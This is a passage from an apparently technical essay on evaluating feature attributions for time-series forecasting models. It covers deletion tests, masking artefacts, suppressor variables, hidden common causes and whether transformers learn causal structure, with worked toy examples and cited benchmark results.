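Planting a known signal in the data lets researchers check whether deletion scores favor the attributions that found it. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) ran this check on classifiers, not forecasters, in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* They generated eight data sets of noisy series, each series 150 steps long and containing one pattern, such as a pulse or a wave. They trained two networks to tell apart two classes, with the pattern in class 1 either twice as strong or twice as long as in class 0. They then measured how well attributions from gradients, Integrated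 Gradients and occlusion overlapped with the planted pattern. A second score compared how much the network's confidence fell when they masked the steps with the highest attributions first and when they masked those with the lowest first.

The overlap scores were better for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, but the deletion scores were better for class 0 in six. For occlusion on one network and the wave of different strengths, the overlap score was 0.31 for class 0 and 0.68 for class 1, while the deletion score with zeros as the mask was 0.56 for class 0 and 0.23 for class 1. Across individual series, the average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the data set and class. A deletion score was therefore a poor guide to whether an attribution had found the pattern.

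Despite this result, the deletion scores may still be right. Baer and colleagues note that a model may rely on only part of a pattern, such as the edges where the level jumps, so a faithful attribution can overlap little with the full pattern. But the result does show that the two tests can't both measure the same property well.

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, an earlier paper by the same group (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), suggests one cause. A classifier may have learned to associate the masking value itself with a class. If the model associates a flat line at zero with class 0, masking the important part of a class 0 series could make the model more confident, even if the attribution is good. The paper reports differences between classes on four real data sets, and these were often largest with the masks that seemed to work best overall.

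Forecasting models have no classes, but a similar problem could easily arise. If masked values are replaced with the average load, the input window changes very little on a mild spring day but a lot during a heat wave. The deletion score would then differ between the two days even if the attributions were equally good. Reporting scores separately for ordinary and extreme days would show whether this happens.

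### Faithfulness or a reaction to strange inputs?

The main objection to deletion tests is that masking removes information but also often creates an off-manifold input, and a large change in the output could come from either. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two well-known fixes. ROAR retrains the model on masked data so that masked inputs are no longer unusual. ROAD fills in the missing parts instead of retraining, and also addresses the problem that the shape of a mask can reveal the answer.

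Retraining doesn't show what the original model depends on, as with the two copies of one signal. A retrained model can use a neighbouring hour in place of a deleted one, even if the original model depends completely on the deleted hour. Šimić and colleagues add that retraining is unrealistic for someone who wants to explain a model already in use.

Better masks don't solve the problem either. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that, for images, the masks that remove information most effectively also take the input out of the normal range fastest. Load data probably has a similar trade-off, where a typical daily curve looks realistic but still contains much of the information the test is supposed to remove.

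Attributions can also score well on faithfulness tests without being faithful. The survey that reported the failed sanity checks also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution for images that beat leading methods on existing tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises attributions directly for the insertion and deletion curves, so a good score on those curves is no longer independent evidence that the attribution is right.

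Šimić and colleagues accept much of the criticism but defend a more careful version of the test. In their early experiments on time-series classifiers, an unsuitable mask could send a predicted probability from 1 to 0 almost immediately, however relevant the masked steps were. They therefore also mask the steps in the opposite order, least relevant first, and compare the results. If the model is just reacting to strange values, the probability should fall at a similar rate in both orders. They also recommend using several kinds of mask and giving more weight to those that suit the model and data. In their experiments with 12 attribution methods, 5 network designs and 23 kinds of mask, no mask or attribution method was best in every case.

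Comparing the two masking orders improves the test and would catch the worst failures. It works less well when masking some cells makes the input more unusual than masking others. For example, a forecaster's highest-scoring cells may be six consecutive recent hours, while its lowest-scoring cells may be scattered over the week. Replacing the recent hours with averages creates a sudden flat stretch just before the forecast, which could disturb the model more than scattered changes would.

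Using several masks is good practice, but averaging over them can hide the most informative result. With Zhao and colleagues' two masks counted equally, signed TempShap beat PAX-TS in 27 of 54 comparisons, but TempShap nearly always won under one mask and PAX-TS nearly always won under the other. It is better to report the results for each mask separately and say which mask resembles the situation the user cares about. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* uses four masks and several "referee" classifiers, trained separately from the model being explained. Testing with referees can show that an explanation highlights generally useful parts of a series, but not that the original model used them.

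*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the dispute by building a forecaster in which a missing input has a definite meaning. The model, IB-Forecast, subtracts each series' level and usual seasonal pattern, splits the remainder into short patches, and forecasts from a selected few. It assumes that unselected patches followed the seasonal pattern, and the deletion test resets patches to that same pattern. IB-Forecast predicts about as accurately as leading forecasters while selecting only 14 to 20% of the patches, and its explanations beat the alternatives on every data set tested.

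This mask is fairer than zero, but the good deletion scores partly follow from the design, because the model and the test define absence in the same way. Unselected values also still have some influence, because they help determine the series' level and the part of the network that selects patches takes all of them as input.

Another option, for time-series foundation models that accept gaps in their input, is to withhold values instead of inventing replacements, as Hertel and colleagues did when they calculated Shapley values. The deletion test would then measure how well the model forecasts with less information, which it was designed to do.

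## Whether attributions reveal causes

A faithful attribution correctly describes the forecaster. Whether it also describes the system being forecast, such as a power grid or river, depends on how the data arose, which testing the forecaster alone cannot establish. An input can get the highest attribution score without affecting the target. But a theorem supports the argument that forecasters learn causes under certain conditions.

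### Prediction, Granger causality and intervention

One series helps to predict another if the two are associated in any way. Granger causality, which goes back to the economist Clive Granger, is a stricter condition. X Granger-causes Y if the pasts of both series together give a better forecast of Y than Y's own past does:

error of the best forecast from the past of X and Y < error of the best forecast from the past of Y

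Versions of Granger causality for many series compare predictions of Y with and without the past of X, and include the past of all the other series in both. Prediction and Granger causality both concern observational data. An intervention changes X, and X is a cause of Y if Y changes as a result.

An input can be a cause and still score zero. Suppose rain raises the level at an upstream gauge the next day, and that level raises the flow downstream a day later:

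level = 0.5 × rain on the previous day

flow = 0.8 × level on the previous day

Rain predicts the flow two days ahead, but it adds nothing if the forecaster also uses the upstream level, so a correct attribution may well give it zero. Yet 10 millimetres less rain would still lower the flow by 4 units. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* separates direct influence, like that of the level, from influence that passes through another input, like that of rain. The zero is correct for rain's direct influence, but it doesn't show that rain has no effect on the river.

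### A hidden common cause

The opposite error is more dangerous, because it invites people to act on something that has no effect. Suppose hot weather raises cold-drink sales within the hour and electricity load an hour later, once buildings have warmed up. The data include sales and load but not temperature:

sales now = u now + e

load now = 2 × (u an hour ago) + ε

Here u is the temperature's deviation from normal, and e and ε are noise. For simplicity, let u be independent from hour to hour, with a variance of 1, and let e have a variance of 0.25. The best forecast multiplies last hour's sales by

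2 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6

This removes 80% of the variance in load that temperature causes. Past load doesn't help at all, because it reflects earlier temperatures. Drink sales therefore Granger-cause load and rank first among the inputs. When sales are 2 units above normal, their score is 3.2 relative to a baseline of normal sales.

If a shop now gives away drinks and raises "sales" by 2 units, the forecast rises by 3.2 and the load stays the same. Knowing the time order doesn't prevent this error, since sales do come before load. Recording the temperature would prevent it in this case, because the best model would then multiply the temperature by 2 and ignore sales. But nothing in the original data shows that a series is missing.

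With cracker prices, unrecorded demand distorted the size of a real effect. For drinks and load, the true effect is zero.

### An input that only cancels noise

An input can also score highly without even being associated with the target. Suppose an electricity meter overstates or understates the load depending on how warm its case is, and a probe inside the case measures this error exactly:

x₁ = signal + noise (the meter)

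x₂ = noise (the probe)

If the target equals the signal, the best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the target exactly. The probe is a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the target that improves the forecast by cancelling noise in another input.

Let the signal have a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 9, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. In one window the signal is 2 and the noise is 3, so the meter reads 5 and the probe reads 3. The baselines are the means:

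| | Meter, x₁ | Probe, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.32 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, or Shapley value with marginal masking | 5 | −3 |
| Shapley value with conditional masking | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Average rise in squared error when masked with the mean | 10 | 9 |

The problem remains under conditional masking. The probe reading alone gives no information about the signal, so learning it first leaves the expected forecast at 0. Learning the meter reading first raises the expected forecast to 0.5, and then learning the probe reading raises it to 2, a change of 1.5. The probe's average contribution over the two orders is 0.75. The probe would also appear nearly as important as the meter in a deletion test.

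Some inputs to real forecasters probably act like this. When the holiday flag for 1 May raised Chronos-2's forecast for 2 May, it offset the previous day's unusually low load. A holiday may have almost no effect on the next day's demand, but its flag is useful for correcting the misleading lagged load.

### Do such scores mislead?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property, under which an input may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP all violate it, as do the usual deletion tests.

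They start with three reasons people want explanations: to check a model against expert knowledge, to discover new relationships, and to find something to change. A suppressor interferes with all three. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age could reject a sound model, or conclude that age is a risk factor. A counterfactual explanation could recommend changing an input that is unrelated to the disease.

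The suppressor's score can be larger than that of the informative input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked this out for two classes and two inputs with correlated noise. The ratio of the best weights is

w₂/w₁ = −c · s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation between the two noise terms, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. With the variances they use in their plots, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 gives the suppressor a slightly larger weight than the informative input. Permutation importance, which shuffles one input and measures the loss of accuracy, did rank the informative input first in their analysis, but it still gave the suppressor a score above zero.

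The reply is that the scores describe the model correctly. The forecaster does subtract the probe reading, and its squared error would rise by 9 on average if the probe failed and the system filled in the mean. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish two meanings of importance, influence on the model and statistical relation to the target. In their terms, both the meter and the probe influence the model, but only the meter is related to the target. They argue that only inputs statistically related to the target should count as important.

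The disagreement is partly about the word "important", but what counts as changing an input matters too:

- Typing a higher probe reading into the forecaster lowers the forecast.
- Warming the actual meter raises both readings equally, so the forecast stays the same.
- Neither changes the load.

Marginal attributions can be used to answer only the first of the three questions, which is the right one for an engineer worried about a broken sensor. So the reply is right about the computation, but Haufe and colleagues' criticism holds for many of the ways people use attributions.

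Their proposed requirement also has a weakness. Suppose load is high when exactly one of two large machines is running, because a limit on the connection shuts both down if they run together. If each machine runs half the time, independently of the other, then load is associated with the two machines' states together but not with either state alone. A method that meets the requirement must give both machines a score of zero, although they are the only causes.

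Meeting the requirement wouldn't reveal causes in other cases either. Pattern, a method Haufe and other colleagues introduced in 2014, scores an input by its covariance with the model's output. It gives the meter 1 and the probe 0, as intended, but it gives cold-drink sales 2.0 because they are strongly associated with the forecast. Haufe and colleagues describe association as necessary but not sufficient.

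### The case that forecasters learn causes

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, make the best case for reading attributions causally. They argue that a transformer trained only to forecast learns which past values directly cause which future ones, and that gradients can extract this information. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. **Conditional exogeneity.** Given the target's recorded direct causes, the hidden influences on it are independent of all the other recorded inputs.
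2. **No same-time effects.** Every cause acts at least one time step before its effect.
3. **Lag coverage.** The window is long enough to include every direct cause.
4. **Faithfulness.** No effect cancels out so exactly that the data show no dependence. This use of the word has nothing to do with how well an explanation describes a model.

The first assumption allows some hidden variables, but not the temperature in the drinks example, which affects load and is also correlated with sales. A perfect thermostat would violate the fourth assumption. If heating exactly offset the cold outside, the indoor temperature would never vary, so it would show no dependence on either cause. Wang and colleagues note that exact cancellation practically never happens by accident, but thermostats are designed to produce it, although real ones do so imperfectly.

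Let p be the true probability density of the target given the whole input window. For each input x, define

H = E[ (∂ log p(target | window) / ∂x)² ]

H measures how sensitive the whole distribution of the target is to x, averaged over the data. Squaring the derivative stops positive and negative sensitivities from cancelling. According to the theorem, H is greater than zero if and only if x is a direct cause of the target.

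The proof has two steps. If x is not a direct cause, the first assumption makes the target independent of x given the direct causes, so the derivative is zero everywhere. Conversely, if the derivative is zero everywhere, the target is independent of x given the other inputs. Faithfulness rules out this independence for direct causes, so x is not a direct cause.

When the noise is normal with a constant variance σ², the formula becomes

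H = G/σ², where G = E[ (∂f/∂x)² ]

and f is the true average of the target given the window. If load really followed 0.6a + 0.3b plus such noise, G would be 0.36 for last hour's load, 0.09 for the load a day ago and zero for everything else.

H is broader than the usual Granger test, which covers only the average forecast. For example, wind might make the load on a solar-heavy grid more variable without changing its average. H would detect that effect, which both G and a forecaster trained on squared error would miss.

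The theorem also assumes that the inputs have a density over a full rectangle, so every combination of values is possible. This excludes cases such as the earlier models f₁ and f₃, where one lag exactly determines the other. The theorem, at least in the form Wang and colleagues prove, also excludes on/off inputs such as a holiday flag.

### How well it recovers simulated causes

To turn a trained transformer into a causal graph, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

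1. Train it to predict the next value of every series from the window.
2. Calculate scores for each predicted series with layer-wise relevance propagation, in a version that multiplies each input by a modified gradient.
3. Average the absolute scores over many windows.
4. For each predicted series, keep the k highest-scoring inputs as its causes.

The scores are only a proxy for G, because they also depend on the size of the inputs. Attention weights were fairly accurate in single-layer models but much less accurate in deep transformers.

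The researchers compared the resulting graphs with the equations of simulated systems. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported edges that are true (precision) with the share of true edges found (recall). A perfect graph scores 1. The comparison methods include PCMCI, which tests whether two series remain dependent after allowing for others, and DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM, which fit linear models:

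| Simulated system | Transformer | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM | PCMCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 series, up to 5 lags | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Linear, 100 series | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Linear, up to 50 lags | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Nonlinear, 25 series | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Nonlinear, noise mixed into the effects | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Linear, ten successive causal graphs, a million steps | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
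| Linear, 10 hidden variables | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The transformer has no advantage on the simplest system, but it does much better on larger or nonlinear ones. This is impressive for a model not trained to find causes. Still, a score of 0.60 on a nonlinear system means about four in ten of its reported edges are wrong.

The setup of the comparison with PCMCI also favours the transformer. The simulated series have three causes each on average, and the transformer's results match a quota of exactly three per series. On the simplest system, that quota gives 30 reported edges when about 27 exist. The transformer found all the true edges, and the quota produced its few false ones. PCMCI also found every true edge there, but it had no quota and reported many extra edges. It was also run with partial correlation, a linear test, even on nonlinear systems.

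The ordinary multivariate Granger test scored only 0.32 on the simplest system, but its precision figures suggest that it did better than this. Precision was 0.20 with 5 lags, 0.10 with 10, 0.04 with 25 and 0.02 with 50, which is one divided by the number of lags. This pattern would result if the test found the right pairs of series and the scoring counted every possible lag as a separate claim.

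A convolutional network did about as well as the transformer in many settings. This fits the theorem, which applies to any model that learns the right distribution, but it means the paper's title is too narrow.

### Hidden variables and same-time effects

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that transformers have no mechanism for hidden variables, and they report that the F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.60 when they hid ten. They attribute the fall to spurious links, but the quota of three edges per series appears to be a simpler explanation. With ten variables hidden, an average of only 13.3 true edges remained among the recorded series, and the transformer still found all of them. The quota again produced 30 edges, so even a perfect ranking could not have achieved an average precision above 13.3/30, or about 0.44, which is what the transformer achieved.

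This experiment therefore doesn't measure how much hidden causes harm the ranking, though the drinks example shows that they can ruin it. A quota makes the errors worse, because it selects three causes for a series even when all its real causes are hidden.

Effects within the same time step cause a similar problem. In daily data, a hot morning raises the load the same day, so the forecaster has no lagged value that captures the effect directly. Yesterday's readings may then get credit because they help predict today's temperature. Whether the second assumption holds can therefore depend on the sampling frequency.

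Wang and colleagues suggest using other methods to correct the transformer's graph. For hidden variables, they run a version of PCMCI that allows for them, but only on the edges already in the graph. For same-time effects, they add every possible same-time edge and use another method to remove the false ones. Both changes improved the graphs in their simulations. But a method that can only remove lagged edges can't restore one the transformer missed, and the causal conclusions also depend on the added method's assumptions.

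### The true distribution and the trained network

Even when all four assumptions hold, the theorem is about the true distribution of the target, which a trained network only approximates. A network that is nearly as accurate as the true distribution can still have large errors in its gradients.

Suppose the electricity price in the next hour, measured from its average, is 0.6 times last hour's load plus independent noise with a variance of 0.64. Last hour's load and the load an hour earlier each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. One forecaster has learned the true equation, while another multiplies each of the two loads by 0.3:

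| Forecaster | Mean squared error | G, last hour | G, hour before |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equation | 0.640 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Split weights | 0.649 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The second forecaster's error is only 1.4% higher, but it gives a load with no direct effect the same score as the real cause. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, could favour this forecaster because its squared weights sum to 0.18 instead of 0.36. With enough data, training should move towards the true equation, but this can require a lot of data. The simulations used between 50,000 and a million time steps, and a million hourly steps would span 114 years.

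A trained network also hardly ever has a gradient of exactly zero, so somebody has to choose a quota or threshold, which the theorem doesn't supply. Wang and colleagues also found that their transformers tended to assign too much importance to the most recent time step, even when the true causes were further back.

The scores were checked by shifting each input by one standard deviation and recording how the forecasts changed. The scores closely matched these changes. This supports the scores as a description of the network, because the shifts were made to the network's input and not to the simulated system. Showing that a series is a cause would require shifting it inside the simulator and letting the simulation continue.

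Chronos-2 did worse than transformers trained on the simulated data. Without further training, it forecast three linear systems fairly well, but the graphs from its gradients were inaccurate. Fine-tuning improved both the forecasts and the graphs. Wang and colleagues conclude that current foundation models are noisy at this task and may not yet be practical for real use.

### Recovering what the forecaster has learned

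A more modest aim is to find the dependencies that a forecaster has learned, whether or not they are causes. Tunyi (2026), in *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations*, proposes a method for this called KARMA. It approximates the forecaster with a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for the next state given the last few states:

1. Sort the values of each series into a few bins, such as low, medium and high.
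2. Find the shortest recent history that the forecaster needs. To do this, replace everything older with a fixed baseline and check that the forecasts change by less than a chosen tolerance on average.
3. For each binned history, run the forecaster on matching windows and record how often its forecast falls in each bin.
4. Measure each input's influence by replacing its bin with every possible bin and comparing the forecast probabilities with their average.
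5. Draw an edge from the input to the forecast if the influence exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a forecaster predicts high load with a probability of 0.9 when one input is high and 0.1 when it is low, whatever the other inputs are. Both probabilities differ from their average of 0.5 by 0.4, so the input's influence is 0.4. This is above a threshold of 0.1, so the input gets an edge.

Tunyi tested KARMA on five artificial linear systems with between 2 and 8 series. It found every true edge in four of them and 71% in the largest, which had 14. Precision was 1.00 except on one mid-sized system, where it was 0.70. The next table compares the ranking of the inputs with the true coefficients, using Kendall's rank correlation:

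| System | True edges | KARMA | TimeSHAP | WinIT | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 series, 1 lag | 2 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| 4 series, 2 lags | 5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 4 series, 3 lags | 7 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 6 series, 3 lags | 9 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| 8 series, 4 lags | 14 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

KARMA's ranking of the inputs is the best or tied for best in every row. However, Tunyi left out Integrated Gradients because it recovers the exact coefficients of a linear model, which would have made the comparison pointless. Integrated Gradients, a simpler method, would therefore have won this test, and any advantage KARMA may have must lie with nonlinear models.

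The second problem, which matters more here, is that the "forecaster" in these tests was the true equation that generated the data, not a trained network. What the model relied on was therefore the same as what caused the data, so the tests can't show whether KARMA distinguishes between the two.

Applied to the drinks forecaster, KARMA should in principle draw an edge from drink sales to load, which would correctly describe the forecaster but not the causes of load. Tunyi makes this distinction explicitly and suggests auditing a model by comparing the forecaster's graph with one that PCMCI finds in the raw data. Agreement would indicate that the model had learned the right causes. But PCMCI would use the same records, which omit temperature, and would probably draw the same false edge. Such an audit can detect when a forecaster has learned relationships its data don't support, but not when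 a common cause is missing from the data.

KARMA's claim that older inputs have no effect is also too strong, because step 2 relies on an average. An input such as a public holiday flag might change the forecast by 1.0 on only ten days a year, which averages to 0.027 per day. KARMA could discard that input at the tolerance of 0.049 that Tunyi used for a pollution forecaster.

### Checking a weather forecaster against physics

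That pollution forecaster is useful for comparing attributions with known physics. Tunyi trained a convolutional network on 11 series of weather and air-pollution measurements from Beijing, with a window of 24 time steps. KARMA found that the network needed only the last four. Dew point, a measure of moisture in the air, had the most influence on the forecasts overall, and its effect on temperature was the strongest link between two different series. Rain and wind direction fell below the threshold of 0.025 and scored zero.

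The link from dew point to temperature is physically plausible, but it could reflect either a direct effect or a common cause. Moist air cools more slowly at night, which would be a direct effect. The same link would also appear if warm, humid air arrived from elsewhere and raised the dew point slightly before the temperature.

The zeros for rain and wind direction are harder to reconcile with physics, because rain washes particles out of the air and wind brings in cleaner or dirtier air. The network might predict well without either input, since recent pollution readings already reflect much of their effect. But the zeros could also result from KARMA's binning, which puts about the same number of values in each bin. If more than two thirds of the hours are dry, both boundaries between three bins are zero, and dry and rainy hours end up in the same bin. KARMA then couldn't detect an effect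 of rain however strongly the network responded to it.

Wang and colleagues ran a more formal check on CausalTime, a benchmark that supplies expected causal links for air-quality, traffic and medical data. The links show only which series affect which, not at what lag. The researchers measured how often a linked pair scored higher than an unlinked one, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
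|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Small feed-forward network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary Granger test | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Best method in the comparison | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

These scores are well above chance, so the gradients contained information about the expected links. But Wang and colleagues changed the model for this test, using a transformer with one layer and one attention head and adding a penalty that favours sparse gradients. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the gradients of an ordinary forecaster.

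Agreement with an expected graph is also weaker evidence of causation than it seems. If the graph links nearby monitoring stations, a method could match it just by finding strongly correlated stations, since neighbours share the same weather. The agreement would be more convincing if the method gave the highest scores to the upwind station at the lag implied by the wind speed, and to another station when the wind turned, because correlation alone is less likely to produce that pattern.

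Rivers offer an even better test. Water takes about 14 hours to travel between the two Delaware gauges, so scores that peak at that lag would match the physics. But a storm moving down the valley could produce a similar delay. A dam release would separate the two explanations, because it raises the upstream level without any rain downstream.

A low attribution score doesn't rule out a cause either. Chronos-2 relied mostly on the downstream gauge's own history, although the water clearly comes from upstream. A low score for the upstream gauge would accurately reflect how Chronos-2 makes its forecasts, but it would be misleading as evidence of what causes the flow downstream.

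### Joint effects and joint causes

Interactions require the same caution. Suppose hot weather raises load only on working days, and the forecaster reads drink sales in place of the missing temperature. If sales track the temperature perfectly, the forecaster will learn the term

0.5 × sales × working-day flag

Relative to a baseline of normal sales on a day off, the Shapley interaction index between sales and the working-day flag is 1.0 on a working day with sales 2 units above normal, the same as for temperature and the flag in the toy forecaster. The interaction is real in the model, and a second model trained on new data from the same system would reproduce it. But giving away drinks on working days would not affect load, because it is the weather and the working day that act jointly, and sales only take the place of the weather in the formula.

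Suppressors can also create interactions. If a meter multiplies the true load by an unwanted factor, and a second sensor records that factor, the best forecast is the meter reading divided by the sensor reading. Take a true load of 2 and a factor of 1.5, so the meter reads 3. With baselines of 0 for the meter and 1 for the factor, the second difference is

3/1.5 − 3/1 − 0/1.5 + 0/1 = −1.0

The forecaster is correcting a measurement, and neither sensor affects the load, so this is not evidence that the two inputs counteract each other in the grid.

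The theorem of Wang and colleagues covers only single inputs. Its reasoning might extend to pairs if there are no hidden variables and the forecaster has learned the true average exactly. A nonzero mixed derivative would then mean that the two causes combine non-additively in the system itself. These conditions are stricter than those for a single input, because a forecaster can have roughly the right first derivatives and still get the second derivatives wrong.

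An experiment can test for a joint cause directly. Suppose a utility wants to know whether remote thermostat control and a discount for saving power reinforce each other. It could randomly assign households to receive both, only one or neither, and calculate

(both − discount only) − (thermostat only − neither)

from their average loads. This is the same second difference as in the forecaster, but it uses measured outcomes instead of predictions. Detecting it takes about four times as many households as detecting an effect of the same size from one measure alone, because it combines four smaller groups.

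The Ontario thermostat scheme randomised participation but not the weather. Larger power savings on hot days than on mild ones would show that the scheme's effect varied between those days, but not that heat was the reason, since people may also be at home more often on hot days.
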